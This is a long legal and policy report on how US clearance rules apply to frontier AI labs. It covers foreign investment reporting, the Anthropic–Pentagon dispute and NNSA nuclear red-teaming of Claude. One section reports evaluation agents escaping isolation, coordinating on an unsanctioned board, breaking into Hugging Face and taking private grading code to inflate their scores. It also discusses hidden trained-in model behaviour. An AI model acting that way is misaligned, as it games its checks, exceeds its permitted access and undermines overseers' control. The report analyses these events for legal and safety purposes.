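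The drug allegation is harder to match to the text of SEAD 3. The newspaper's sources said that Musk had to report even prescribed ketamine. SEAD 3 requires employees to report their own drug-related treatment and their colleagues' illegal use or misuse of drugs, but it does not list ordinary use of a prescribed drug. Agencies can add their own requirements, and one may have done so here.

### Rumors and the case of *Becker v. Philco*

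Part 117 forbids adverse information reports "based on rumor or innuendo." SEAD 3 sets a lower bar for what cleared employees tell the FSO about each other, including unexplained wealth and suspected mental health problems that could affect someone's ability to protect secrets. The FSO has to check whether a suspicion has a factual basis before sending it on. Suppose an engineer hears that a cleared colleague owes money to a casino. The lab can't report that rumor alone, but it would have a fact to report if a court then ordered it to withhold part of the colleague's wages for a debt.

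The ban on reporting rumor would have given SpaceX a reason to ignore press speculation about Musk. It would not have covered his own posts, because his public statements about which drugs he takes or whom he has met are not rumor. People whose jobs depended on him would still have had to judge whether a given post contained anything reportable. The rule also requires contractors to tell all their staff about federal hotlines, where they can report security problems without going through the company.

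Part 117 protects a company from a defamation suit over a report that the rule or a contract required, even if the report turns out to be false and ends the employee's career. It cites the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Becker v. Philco Corporation* (1967) as authority.

Leo Becker and James Taglia worked with classified papers at Philco, an electronics company with a defense contract. In the summer of 1962, a disgruntled employee who had been fired told the company that the two were suspected of mishandling secrets. Philco's security officer investigated, a vice president heard their side, and the company reported the matter to the Defense Department. The government suspended their clearances pending a hearing. Without access they were of no use to Philco, and they lost their jobs in January 1963 and sued for libel.

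The appeals court assumed that Philco's report was untrue and still ruled for the company. Philco's contract required it to report every suspected compromise immediately and left it no discretion. The court said this duty covered false accusations as well as true ones, "perhaps encompassing even rumors." Because the government had entrusted Philco with its secrets, the court gave the company the same absolute immunity as a federal official making a confidential internal report. It did not decide whether the two men could recover their clearances or lost wages by other means.

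The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 1967. Chief Justice Warren dissented, arguing that the lower court had gone much too far. He wrote that the Defense Department had never tried to give contractors immunity, and that a private company could now ruin a worker's reputation with a report it knew to be false, even though a politician could sue a newspaper for deliberately lying about him.

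His objection still has force, because an honest company needs no protection for deliberate lies. A qualified immunity, which a worker could defeat by proving malice, would shield an FSO who made an honest mistake. But it would also let an angry employee put the FSO through a trial over malice, and some companies would report less as a result. The present ban on reporting rumor narrows the problem somewhat. The immunity covers only reports that the rule or a contract requires, so a company that passed on gossip might not be immune.

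### A conference abroad

Suppose a researcher at the example lab, who has Secret access, accepts an invitation to talk about her unclassified work at a conference in Singapore. The trip is not part of her duties on the Defense Department contract, so she treats it as unofficial travel. Before leaving, she gives the FSO her dates, itinerary, carriers, passport details and emergency contact. She also lists any foreign companions, and the foreign officials, companies or individuals she plans to meet and why. SEAD 3 requires approval before departure, though agencies can waive this. The FSO gives her a link to official safety advice, which is a step in DCSA's *SEAD3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting and Activities Checklist* (2022).

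At the conference she talks to dozens of foreign researchers, and she has to report almost none of these conversations because SEAD 3 exempts limited or casual public contact. But she should report her relationship with a professor from Seoul who becomes a friend and regular correspondent. On the last evening, a stranger asks which military network the lab's model runs on and offers her a generous consulting fee. She tells the FSO as soon as she can, and the lab reports a suspicious contact to DCSA. If the approach looks like possible espionage at one of the lab's locations, the lab must also report it to the FBI. When she adds an unplanned weekend in Malaysia, she has five business days after her return to report the change.

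None of these reports requires her to submit her slides. The government learns where she went and whom she planned to see, but the lab and any publication terms in its contract govern the talk itself. Only people with clearances have to file these reports, so an uncleared colleague on the same panel files nothing. Researchers who travel constantly may find the forms tiresome, and some may decline classified work to avoid them.

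### Talks with a foreign fund

The foreign state fund that owns 8 percent of the example lab now proposes to buy enough shares to choose most of the board. The lab must tell DCSA without waiting for a signed deal, because the eCFR text requires a contractor to report the details in writing when it enters into discussions that "may reasonably lead to effective ownership or control by a foreign interest."

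That wording leaves room for judgment. A proposed price and a draft list of board seats almost certainly count, but praise for the company from the fund's manager over a friendly lunch probably does not. The lab should make sure any confidentiality agreement with the fund allows the lab to talk to DCSA. If the lab's shares trade publicly and the fund sends it a Schedule 13D, the form that large investors file when they may seek influence, the lab must forward a copy to DCSA.

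If the sale goes ahead, the lab updates its SF 328 and reports the new ownership. It also lists the new directors, with their citizenship and whether each has a clearance or will stay excluded from classified information. If the buyer is American, the lab would avoid questions about foreign control but would still have to report the change in ownership. A frontier lab that raises billions of dollars every few months, often from overseas, could have to notify DCSA before many of its funding rounds.

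Small stakes are easier to miss. Investors in China secretly acquired shares in SpaceX before its public offering, and one had ties to Chinese military contractors, according to Elliott and Kaplan (2026), in *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes*. The reporters had to go to court to learn about that investor. Such a minority holding would not by itself give anyone control of SpaceX. A contractor can report only the investors it knows about. A lab would be sensible to ask who is behind a fund before accepting its money, since DCSA may ask later.

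### AI agents that break out of a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation calculated the agents' scores. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

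If agents at the example lab did something similar, the lab's reporting duties under § 117.8(f), which applies to cleared defense contractors, would depend first on which computers the agents had entered.

If the agents had escaped their restrictions on a system that DCSA had approved for Secret data, the lab would have to report the cyber incident immediately. It would describe the technique, summarize any Defense Department information at risk and supply a sample of any malicious software it had isolated. The lab would have to report even though the intruder was its own model, because a cyber incident does not need a human attacker or a hostile government. If the agents had moved Secret data somewhere it did not belong, the lab would also have to begin the inquiry for lost or compromised information.

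For activity on an ordinary research network, what the lab must report under § 117.8(f) depends on its contracts. A defense contract may require a report if the agents reached a computer that held sensitive but unclassified military information. If they reached only the lab's own code and another company's servers, the contract may not require one. The adverse information rule does not require one either, because an agent is not an employee with a clearance.

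A cleared company must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage on an ordinary network too. In the first hours of a break-in, the security team might not know whether it is watching the company's own AI agents or a foreign hacker who has taken control of them. It should call the FBI then, without waiting for certainty. Once the team establishes that the agents were only trying to improve their scores, the case for calling the incident espionage would be weak.

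A failure on an ordinary network could become DCSA's business under one other rule in section 117.8, which requires contractors to report events that affect the proper safeguarding of classified information. If the lab ran the same model on its Secret system, an escape on the ordinary network would be a good reason to doubt the Secret system's controls, and the lab should tell DCSA. A lab that used a different model for classified work could more reasonably decide that it had nothing to report.

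The government's right to investigate has a similar limit. After a reportable cyber incident, Defense Department staff can ask the lab for access to equipment and information for forensic analysis. But the lab has to give them access only to determine whether someone took information created by or for the department and, if so, which information. The staff could not use this provision to demand the model's weights simply to study why it had misbehaved.

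Section 117.8 therefore does not require a lab to report an AI model just because it is dangerous. If a lab's unclassified tests showed that a model could deceive its overseers or help a novice make a weapon, the lab would not have to report those results to DCSA, although state laws on frontier AI may require separate incident reports. The lab also would not have to report to DCSA if hundreds of its agents attacked another company. But it would have to start an inquiry at once if an agent copied even one Secret paragraph into an unclassified log.

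## Anthropic and the Pentagon: government reviews and how a clearance ends

In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The label keeps a company's products out of sensitive military computer systems on the ground that someone might use them for sabotage. By then the department's security agency, DCSA, had cleared Anthropic to receive Top Secret information. The two decisions rest on different laws, and the designation did not cancel the clearance. But a company in Anthropic's position could still lose its clearance even if it never mishandled classified information.

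### From a job advert to a Top Secret clearance

Anthropic's job adverts roughly outline its early steps toward a clearance. In 2024 the company sought a facility security officer, a role tied to testing its models for national security risks. A 2025 role involved guiding the clearance process, and a 2026 advert describes a team responsible for the company's facility clearances. As with OpenAI, the adverts alone would leave some doubt about what clearances the company held and when.

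A lawsuit removed most of that doubt. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. She relied on a declaration from Anthropic that the government had not disputed. She did not date the grant but placed it before the dispute came to a head on February 27, 2026, so DCSA must have started vetting the company by late August 2024.

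Eighteen months is more than twice the seven or eight months the example lab might need for a Secret clearance. The higher clearance level explains little of the gap, because a Top Secret clearance for one person takes only about six weeks longer on average than a Secret one. Foreign investment could cause a delay at any lab that raises money abroad, but Lin's order does not explain the delay.

Anthropic could do some of its work with the military without its own clearance. A cleared partner can run a model on a classified network while the lab that trained it only supplies the software. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement of its own, worth up to $200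 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). When Anthropic filed that complaint in March 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems.

### Two limits on military use

The department's suppliers used Claude under a looser policy than Anthropic's ordinary customers did. The policy allowed uses such as analyzing foreign intelligence and carrying out offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human oversight. Both limits were in force when DCSA granted the clearance.

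In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic objected that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI makes possible things that Congress never considered when it wrote the existing laws.

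Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the military decides which lawful operations to carry out and that a supplier could not veto them. In January 2026 he ordered his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let him compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

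Amodei publicly refused on February 26 and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Defense Department. Hegseth then posted an announcement of the designation. He also barred everyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defense.

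The formal designation letter is dated March 3, and Anthropic received it on March 4. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. As he read it, a defense contractor could not use Claude directly in its work for the department but could keep using it for everything else. He also promised to supply the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the department needed to change suppliers.

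### Whether Anthropic could sabotage its own model

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its reasons for the designation in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He objected that the company wanted terms stricter than the law, had sought a role in approving operations, and had grown hostile in the press. An Anthropic executive had also asked one of the department's software suppliers about the use of Claude in an operation. Michael called the company an "unacceptable national security threat." Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

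Anthropic answered the technical charge with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, the company cannot see what users type, alter the model, or shut it down. A model does not change by itself after installation, and the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it.

The government's lawyers then changed their argument. They wrote that the department's true concern was that Anthropic might supply a new version of its model that it had secretly altered, rather than that it had real-time access. This argument is harder to dismiss, because a test may miss behavior that someone has trained into a model and hidden. But the same risk applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect, so the remaining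 difference was whether the department trusted the company.

Some of the distrust was understandable. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander would not want to depend on that call. Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei also told the department that the company had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. These episodes are fair reasons to prefer a more compliant supplier, but none is evidence of planned sabotage.

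### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had issued designations under two laws. The March 4 letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement statute, and Anthropic challenged that designation in Lin's court in San Francisco. It challenged a parallel designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain law, directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

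Lin suspended the government's actions on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that § 3252 deals with sabotage by an adversary and gave Hegseth no power to order a boycott. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with its claims against some agencies. The department remained free to buy AI from other companies.

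The government said it would have acted the same way even if Anthropic had kept quiet, because it could not trust the company. Lin replied that the two limits had been in place for two years, during which officials had praised Anthropic and given it high levels of clearance. Her argument has some merit, because DCSA is not allowed to clear a company that it thinks poses an unacceptable risk to national security. But a clearance is weak evidence of how a model will behave, or of what officials learned after they granted it.

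Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against Lin's decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He agreed that national security should not end judicial review, but thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. In March, a White House spokesperson had said more bluntly, in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*, that Trump would not let the company dictate how the military operates.

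The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to that view. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered it, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

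On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation 2–1. The majority held that the department had enough evidence to think that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

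One designation is therefore unlawful and the other stands. ABC News reported in September that Lin's ruling was still in effect. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

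It is less clear how much classified work Anthropic still has. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled its contracts with the company after the March letter and began removing Claude from its systems. But government lawyers told Lin that the government had not terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. She attributed that to her March 26 order, which had restored the earlier situation.

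### What a DCSA review examines

Under § 117.7 of the rule (*Procedures*, Code of Federal Regulations), DCSA carries out recurring reviews to verify that a cleared company protects classified information and follows Part 117. It sets the frequency and scope of these reviews according to risk. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced.

Suppose DCSA reviews the example lab, which now stores Secret material in its own building. The reviewers first ask for the lab's latest self-inspection report, which the lab must keep until after the next DCSA review. The self-inspection has to cover the lab's classified work, information and computer systems, its insider threat program and the general state of its security. It must also include a sample of documents staff have marked as classified. If the report lists a broken alarm and the chief executive has since certified that the lab took appropriate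 corrective action, the reviewers can test the alarm.

Reviewers then interview employees in private, so a manager cannot insist on sitting in. The lab has to provide a suitable place during working hours. A reviewer might ask an engineer what she would do if a stranger at a conference asked about her contract, or how she decided that a paragraph was Secret. Interviews are a good way to find out whether employees follow the lab's written procedures.

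The reviewers can also walk through any area the lab controls, including its ordinary research offices. If a representative of the lab is present, they may open cabinets that are not approved for classified material to check that nobody has put any there. This could include the cabinet of a researcher who has never done classified work, though § 117.7 does not call for the reviewers to assess her research. The personnel files that the lab must hand over on request include those it keeps at another site.

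DCSA grades the results on a five-step scale: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal and unsatisfactory. The scale is the agency's own practice, since § 117.7 does not mention ratings. GAO counted more than 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025. With about 12,500 cleared facilities, that averages roughly one review per facility every two years and nine months. A frontier lab could expect more frequent reviews if DCSA judged it an attractive target for spies.

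If the lab thinks a requirement is impractical, it can ask for a waiver, propose another safeguard and say how long the waiver should last. It must follow the original requirement until DCSA approves the waiver. It can complain to ISOO about how DCSA runs the program, though the rule encourages it to raise the problem with DCSA first.

If DCSA had reviewed Anthropic in February 2026, neither of the company's two limits on Claude would have been an obvious subject of the review, because Part 117 does not require a company's products to do whatever the government wants.

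### Three ways to lose a clearance

*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (§ 117.9 of the Code of Federal Regulations) gives DCSA two ways to end a facility clearance and one way to restrict it.

| Action | Ground | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative termination | The company asks for it, or DCSA finds that the company no longer needs access | The clearance ends, and the company returns classified material or disposes of it as instructed |
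| Invalidation | Section 117.9 names none | The company cannot bid for or win new classified work, but may continue existing contracts if the contracting agency agrees |
| Revocation | The company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or cannot meet the rule's security requirements | The clearance ends, and the company returns or disposes of classified material |

Termination does not imply fault. If the example lab's only classified contract ended and no agency wanted another, DCSA would consult the agencies concerned and could then terminate the lab's clearance. Revocation, which does imply fault, would be appropriate if the chief executive let staff put Secret data on the lab's ordinary servers and refused to stop.

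Invalidation is meant for problems that the company may be able to fix. If the foreign state fund bought control of the lab before DCSA had accepted a remedy, the agency might invalidate the clearance while it negotiated with the lab. The 60 engineers could stay on their contract if the Defense Department agreed, but the lab could not compete for the next one. Because the military picks new AI suppliers every few months, even a short invalidation could be expensive.

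Either kind of ending could make it hard to settle what the lab must return. A lab that had only sent engineers to a military site would have little to give back. But if it had trained a model on Secret data in its own secure room, the weights of that version would probably count as classified, and the lab would have to surrender or destroy them. It would keep the original model, which it had trained without government secrets.

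When DCSA invalidates or revokes a company's clearance, § 117.9 gives the company no right to the kind of hearing an individual can request.

### Why the designation left the clearance in place

A supply chain designation restricts what the department may buy, while a facility clearance determines what classified information a company may receive. The definition in § 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. A company could sell a compromised product while protecting classified information perfectly, or sell a sound product while mishandling Top Secret documents.

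The procedures differ too. Before using § 3252, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress. Department rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. None of these steps requires a DCSA security review or ends, invalidates or revokes a clearance under § 117.9.

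Anthropic's filings fit this reading. On March 9, six days after the designation, Anthropic told the court that the government had consistently given its staff the clearances they needed for classified work, and that those clearances "remain in place today." Although the statement covers only employees' clearances, these would have been of little use at Anthropic if DCSA had ended the company's facility clearance. In her account of the facts, Lin says that DCSA granted the facility clearance and mentions no later step to remove it. This is good evidence that the facility clearance survived the first days of the dispute, but weaker evidence that it is still in force in December.

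To keep a clearance, a company must not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests." Michael's memo described Anthropic in almost the same words. If the department believed the memo, it may have had grounds to tell DCSA to reconsider the clearance. It apparently did not, which is slight evidence for Lin's view that officials never really feared sabotage, although they may have thought the designation was enough.

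### If the classified contracts disappear

The designation could still lead indirectly to the loss of Anthropic's clearance. This is an inference from § 117.9, and no public document in the dispute describes DCSA taking this step.

A company can keep a clearance only while it needs access to classified information. If the Defense Department stops buying from Anthropic and other defense contractors stop using it as a subcontractor, Anthropic will no longer need access for Defense Department work. DCSA could then terminate the clearance administratively, without showing that Anthropic had done anything wrong or that Claude was dangerous. Lin's ruling would probably not prevent this, because it lets the department end its contracts by lawful means.

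Anthropic could still need its clearance to work for another customer. Under the rule, a legitimate requirement of the US government or a foreign one can establish that need, so a single classified project for an intelligence agency might be enough. Officials have kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos, its model with strong hacking skills. The National Security Agency had begun to deploy it by around April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If that work requires Anthropic's staff to see classified information, DCSA would have to consider it before ending the clearance.

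Losing a clearance this way would carry no stigma, but it would be slow to reverse. Anthropic would need a new sponsor, and its first application took 18 months. Its cleared employees could take their eligibility to a rival that still had classified work.

### How much leverage a clearance gives the government

In February, officials tried to pressure Anthropic by threatening to use the Defense Production Act and the supply chain designation. Both were much bigger threats than the loss of a clearance. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while the company told the court that the designation and the boycott could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, mostly because private customers would leave. A clearance protects a small part of the income of a lab that sells mainly to businesses and the public. Losing one would do far more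 harm to a start-up that depended on classified contracts.

Ending the clearance in March would also have been inconvenient for the department. It was giving itself six months to replace Claude and expected Anthropic to keep providing the service. Anthropic might have needed cleared engineers to fix faults in it.

The government also did not need to change Anthropic's clearance to stop its classified work. After the president's post, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons agency, issued stop-work orders to the company. A clearance does not require any agency to share secrets with the company that holds it. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order did not depend on the clearance either.

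Still, the government has more freedom over a clearance than over most of its other dealings with a lab. DCSA can review a company more often, or without warning, and it can invalidate a clearance under a section that lists no required grounds. It could also reconsider the eligibility of one of the three officials who must be cleared. If the chief executive lost eligibility, the company would have to find another senior management official or lose its clearance.

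A lab that suspected retaliation could sue, as Anthropic did, but the courts might be less willing to help. *Egan* left the merits of clearance decisions to the executive branch. That case was about an individual, but a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a company. Lin closely examined the department's reasons for the designation and found them implausible, but another judge might decline to examine DCSA's reasons unless officials had stated their motives publicly, for example on social media.

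A clearance gives the lab little leverage in return. The two limits depended on a contract, and Anthropic could not use its cleared staff to check whether the military was following it. Under the need-to-know rule, an engineer assigned to fix a fault would have no evident reason to learn which targets a commander chose with Claude's help.

Part 117 did not stop Amodei from criticizing the department, and it does not make a company's clearance depend on agreeing with its customer. The designation put more pressure on speech than the clearance did. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened to chill professional debate about the dangers of AI. The government's lawyers also cited in court an angry message that Amodei had sent his staff on the day of the president's post, accusing the department and OpenAI of lying. Someone had leaked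 the message, and Amodei apologized for its tone. It was not classified, so the rules protecting the government's secrets at Anthropic did not cover it.

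## Nuclear safety tests of Claude: what a cleared lab may publish

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began working with Anthropic in April 2024 to find out whether the company's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It issued stop-work orders to Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic has published figures for a safeguard that came out of this work, but not the test results. Classification law explains only part of this secrecy, because agreements with agencies and a company's own caution can also prevent a lab from publishing results. A cleared lab has to work out which of these applies each time it publishes.

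### Tests in a top secret setting

Claude 3 Sonnet was the first model the NNSA tested, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA specialists tried to get the model to give out dangerous nuclear information, a practice called red teaming. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. The pilot program ran through February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

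Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests. The public learned that the NNSA had questioned Claude for months, but not whether any of the answers alarmed the testers.

Anthropic probably had no facility clearance when the tests began, but it didn't need one because the NNSA's own staff did the red teaming. The government could find out whether the model was dangerous, but Anthropic had no obvious way to fix a problem that the testers could not describe.

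After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which help to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the indicators with the company's team. Anthropic used them to build a classifier, a second AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

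### What the classifier figures show

Anthropic announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The company had tested it on artificial prompts because the NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic generated more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic then refined the classifier and tested it again.

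In these preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the test prompts were weapons queries. Every error was a missed weapons query, and these misses made up 5.2 percent of the weapons queries and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been weapons queries. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 percent of harmless conversations would still make no errors on 80 of them about one time in 20. Real users ask about nuclear weapons rarely and mostly for innocent reasons, so false alarms could outnumber real threats even if the false alarm rate were low.

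The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. It flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East, but a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reported that it worked well on real traffic but gave no error rates for that traffic.

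Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the promise that Claude won't help build a bomb is security theater. She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. A model might still reveal secrets it had never read, because people have worked out sensitive designs from open sources. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using public information. The NNSA's unpublished results are the best available evidence on whether Claude could do something similar.

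### When the government can classify a lab's own work

The NNSA's test results belong to the government, which can classify them. Under section 117.13(f) of the eCFR text, the government can classify information that a contractor such as a lab originates outside a classified contract only if it incorporates classified information to which the contractor already had access. The government must also own the information at least in part, control it, or have produced it or had it produced.

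A finding does not meet either condition just because it is dangerous. If the example lab finds, using only public data, that its model can break into the control systems of power stations, the government cannot classify the finding under this paragraph. An official could have classified the same finding as Secret if a government team had made it.

If a lab believes that something it produced may need classification, it must protect the material as though it were already classified, mark it as awaiting a decision, and send it to the agency with an interest in the subject. Paragraph (f) sets no deadline for the agency's decision. The lab can still mark the material as its own proprietary information, unless it developed the work from government material.

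The duty to ask depends on what the lab believes, so it works best at a company whose staff can recognize classified information in their field. A lab without such staff might publish something it should have submitted for review, or submit ordinary research and wait months for an answer.

### Restricted Data that a lab produces itself

Nuclear information is the exception, because the Energy Department may classify Restricted Data even when it is privately generated. Section 117.13(f) mentions this power at its end and cites 10 CFR 1045.21, which no longer exists. The Department of Energy (2018) moved that section's contents to § 1045.90 in a rule that took effect in January 2019, almost two years before the Defense Department published Part 117 with the old number.

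The rule's substance has barely changed. The Code of Federal Regulations' old text, *Privately generated restricted data* (2013), let the Department of Energy classify nuclear information that a private person produced without a government contract. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy could do this, personally and in writing, and the eCFR text of § 1045.45 keeps that limit. The department must also announce each decision in the Federal Register, though the notice need not reveal any details. The department used this power in 2001 for SILEX, an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers.

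Private nuclear work can be classified because the Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by its subject, regardless of who produced it. Zhang and Henderson describe the result as the "born secret" doctrine, under which certain weapons information is classified from the moment someone creates it. Executive Order 13526, by contrast, covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls.

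The main example is a 1979 case involving the magazine *The Progressive*. Howard Morland had written an article for it that used interviews and public material to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the danger lay in putting the concepts together, and a judge barred publication with some reluctance. No higher court settled the question because the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

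The doctrine and the regulation are hard to reconcile. If weapons information is born secret, Phillips's design was Restricted Data as soon as he drew it, but not if the secretary must first decide so in writing. The wording of § 1045.90 favors requiring a written decision, but *The Progressive* shows that the government may go to court before that question is settled. The Act also carries criminal penalties for communicating Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States.

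A lab can still predict much of what will be classified. The Department of Energy presumes that mathematics, basic science and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified, and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data. For new information, its classification director weighs whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help a terrorist or a hostile state, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Officials may not use classification to prevent embarrassment, hide lawbreaking or restrain competition.

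An interpretability method, which helps researchers understand what happens inside a model, should therefore raise no problem even if someone tests it on a model that can answer questions about nuclear physics. A working bomb design in the model's output could raise one. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can retrieve such a design from openly released weights, the weights might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. No court has ruled on either idea.

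A facility clearance changes little here, because the Atomic Energy Act applies to labs with or without one. The Energy Department's regulation has a conditional expiry date of July 13, 2031, which the secretary can extend (Department of Energy, 2026). If it lapsed, the Act would still apply, but labs would lose the rule that only the department's top two officials can make the decision on private work.

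### Approval for unclassified statements

A cleared lab also needs prior review to release unclassified information "pertaining to a classified contract" under section 117.15(h)(8). The DD 254 or the contracting agency specifies how to request that review. The lab states roughly when and where it wants to publish, keeps a copy of each approval for DCSA's next inspection, and requests clearance again for any information it later develops on the subject.

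The contractor can announce a few things without asking, unless the agency has specifically prohibited it:

- that it has received a contract, and the subject in general terms if the subject is not classified
- the method or type of contract
- the total value, unless that would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area or classified quantities of weapons and equipment
- whether it will hire or dismiss employees
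- anything officials have already approved for release, or have authorized in a specific agreement with the company

The paragraph does not limit the agency's reasons for saying no, and it sets no deadline. A lab that expects to publish research connected with a contract should therefore negotiate a review period before it signs.

The scope of "pertaining to" is less clear. Aircraft makers build military jets for the military, but a frontier lab may run the same model on a Secret network and in a public chatbot. A report on the model's general abilities does not pertain to the classified contract merely because one customer's work is classified. But if an engineer finds a fault on the Secret network and her colleagues reproduce it in the public version, the lab should ask before publishing the result. Although the reproduction uses no classified data, publishing it could reveal how the military's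 copy fails.

### Four documents

Suppose the example lab wants to publish four documents in the same month.

An interpretability paper is the easiest to publish if its researchers used the lab's own model and public data, without government help. The lab can post it without asking anyone because it contains no classified information and is unrelated to the contract. This is true even if a co-author is cleared, provided she did not include anything she learned on the contract.

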